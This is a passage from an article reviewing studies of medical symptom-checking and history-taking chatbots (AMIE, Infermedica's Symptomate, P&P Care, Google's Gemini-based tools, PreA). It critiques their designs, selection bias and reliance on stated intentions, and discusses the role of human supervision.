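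It also left out the hardest part of self-triage, deciding whether to seek emergency care, because clinic staff had already judged that every patient in the study could do without it. They should have screened out a student with a sudden severe headache before the student reached AMIE. The study also excluded patients with mental health complaints and those known to be pregnant, and required everyone to have a computer or other device larger than a phone.

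A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, but no doctor had to. This is only mildly reassuring, because if one conversation in 50 needed stopping, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 conversations (0.98¹⁰⁰). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats when they talked to the patients straight afterwards. Someone using a chatbot at home would not get those corrections.

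### Infermedica's questionnaire and chatbot

Infermedica, a company that makes symptom checkers, has compared two ways of asking people about their symptoms. Its public website, Symptomate, offered visitors either a traditional questionnaire with fixed answers or a conversation with an LLM. In both, the same statistical engine chose the questions and the recommendation. The LLM turned what people typed into symptoms that the engine could use. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116,890 completed sessions from January to August 2025. Infermedica staff co-wrote the paper.

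The conversations took about twice as long, with a median of over eight minutes, and collected slightly more symptoms and risk factors (36 versus 32). Some of the extra items may be errors, since only 73% of what the LLM extracted was correct in an internal check of 2,500 messages.

After making its recommendation, the site asked people what they intended to do. The five levels it could recommend are nearly the same as the Oxford trial's. The table shows how many intended to follow the recommendation. The second row comes from subtracting the published counts for the other levels from the totals.

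| Recommended care | Questionnaire | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-care | 61.9% of 525 | 85.4% of 625 |
| Routine or urgent outpatient visit | 32.7% of 3,940 | 29.4% of 3,417 |
| Emergency room | 10.5% of 949 | 23.7% of 723 |
| Ambulance | 4.9% of 554 | 11.5% of 339 |
| All levels | 29.2% of 5,968 | 34.3% of 5,104 |

Marecka and colleagues emphasise the higher overall figure for conversations and the large differences at the two ends of the scale. But for outpatient visits, about two-thirds of the answers, people who had used the conversation were slightly less likely to intend to follow the advice.

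The differences may have little to do with the conversation. Visitors chose which version to use, and people who pick a chatbot may already trust it more. Only 54% of those who started a conversation finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Of those who finished, 31.2% of the chatbot group and 5.9% of the questionnaire group answered the question about their plans. The comparison therefore includes about one in six people who started a conversation and one in 23 who started the questionnaire. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that can't show what the people who didn't answer intended to do.

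Among people whom the chatbot told to call an ambulance and who answered the question about their plans, nearly nine in ten didn't plan to call one. Some may have been trying out the site with invented symptoms, and others may have been right to think the advice excessive. Nobody checked which level of care these people needed, so we can't tell whether following or ignoring the advice was the right decision.

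*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that the experiments and surveys it found on chatbots for symptoms mostly measured what people intended to do and rarely measured whether they sought care.

### Teaching people how to talk to a chatbot

Researchers can try teaching people to use a chatbot better instead of changing the chatbot. A Chinese team did this with P&P Care, a primary care chatbot that also runs on GPT-4o mini. They designed it with patients, carers and community health workers, who had told them that people struggled to start a conversation, steer it and correct the chatbot's mistakes. The team then made video lessons of 30 seconds or less on these skills.

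In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the lessons on 2,113 people from cities and villages in 11 provinces. Everyone consulted the chatbot, but only a randomly chosen half had the lessons first. The trial therefore measures the effect of the lessons and can't show whether the chatbot itself is useful. The researchers wanted to include a group receiving ordinary care, but there were too few doctors, and those available were reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

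The main outcome was how well people understood their own health needs, which assessors judged from the conversations. The average score, apparently out of five, was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people (0.76 points against 0.38), and people in cities gained more than people in the countryside.

A few very short videos made a clear difference to how people talked to a chatbot, which is encouraging for those, like Flashman, who want to teach the public to use these tools. The result doesn't show whether people would go on to choose the right care, because the lessons taught them how to hold a conversation and the assessors then marked that conversation. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's usefulness hardly changed (4.21 against 4.09).

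Li and colleagues also report that all the chatbot's answers, across more than 2,000 consultations, were safe and free of invented facts. That is hard to reconcile with the error rates other researchers find, and the checks may not have been strict enough.

### Letting the chatbot lead

PreA, AMIE and Infermedica's tools all lead the conversation, whereas participants in the Oxford trial mostly had to lead it themselves. The studies don't establish whether leading the conversation is what makes a medical chatbot work, because these systems also differ from the Oxford chatbots in their models, instructions and users, and none of the studies compared versions of the same chatbot that did and didn't ask questions.

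Two studies by Google come closer. The larger, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), gave American adults a chatbot in the Google Health app to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. All participants used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only its hidden instructions differed between groups. One group's chatbot was instructed to gather background, explain what to expect at the visit, give health information, suggest questions for the doctor and write a summary. The control group's chatbot had brief instructions to answer health questions without giving diagnoses or medical advice, and to keep a summary.

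Afterwards, 73.8% of people with the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the completed conversations rated 67.2% of the structured ones and 50.6% of the others as comprehensive in every respect. They found little difference in safety.

Since the model was the same, the difference came from either the instructions or who stayed in the study. The second is a real possibility because the researchers randomized 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that counted, and the survey results cover only 79 conversations in the control group and 381 in the other. The instructions were also tested together, so nobody can tell whether asking for background mattered more than, say, suggesting questions for the doctor.

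Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the participants' own. A person could feel well prepared after a conversation that a doctor rated poorly. Similarly, GPT-4o's users in the Oxford trial were more willing to recommend LLMs, though they had not made better decisions.

In the other Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, called Wayfinding AI, to ask users for missing details. They had 130 American adults discuss a health question of their own with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order, for at least three minutes each. Participants found the questioning version more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people had said they didn't mind waiting several turns for an answer if the questions seemed worthwhile.

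That removes the worry that people would lose patience with chatbots that ask questions before answering. But the questioning version also had a different screen layout, with its best answer so far in a separate column, so the questions may not fully explain the result. Participants also brought their own problems, so there were no known correct answers to mark them against.

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could use the scenarios that Bean and colleagues published and one current model, telling the model to lead the interview with one group of participants and giving it no such instruction with a second. They would then score the level of care that people choose. A third group using ordinary search would show whether either version improves on search.

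### Human help and supervision

PreA's trial isolated one kind of human help by having some patients use the chatbot with staff beside them and others use it alone. Their consultations with the specialist averaged 3.17 minutes with staff support and 3.14 minutes without. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% margin on that difference is about 16 seconds, so staff support can't have made much difference to consultation time. This is useful for a hospital, which can let patients use the chatbot on their own. But the staff were there to help people use the chatbot, and the trial doesn't show that patients would be equally safe without seeing a doctor afterwards.

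No study has isolated the effect of clinical supervision. A doctor watched over all of AMIE's patients, and all of PreA's went on to see a specialist, who could catch anything the chatbot had missed. To measure how much supervision protects people, researchers would have to withhold it from some of them, which would be hard to justify with real patients until the chatbots have performed well on written cases.
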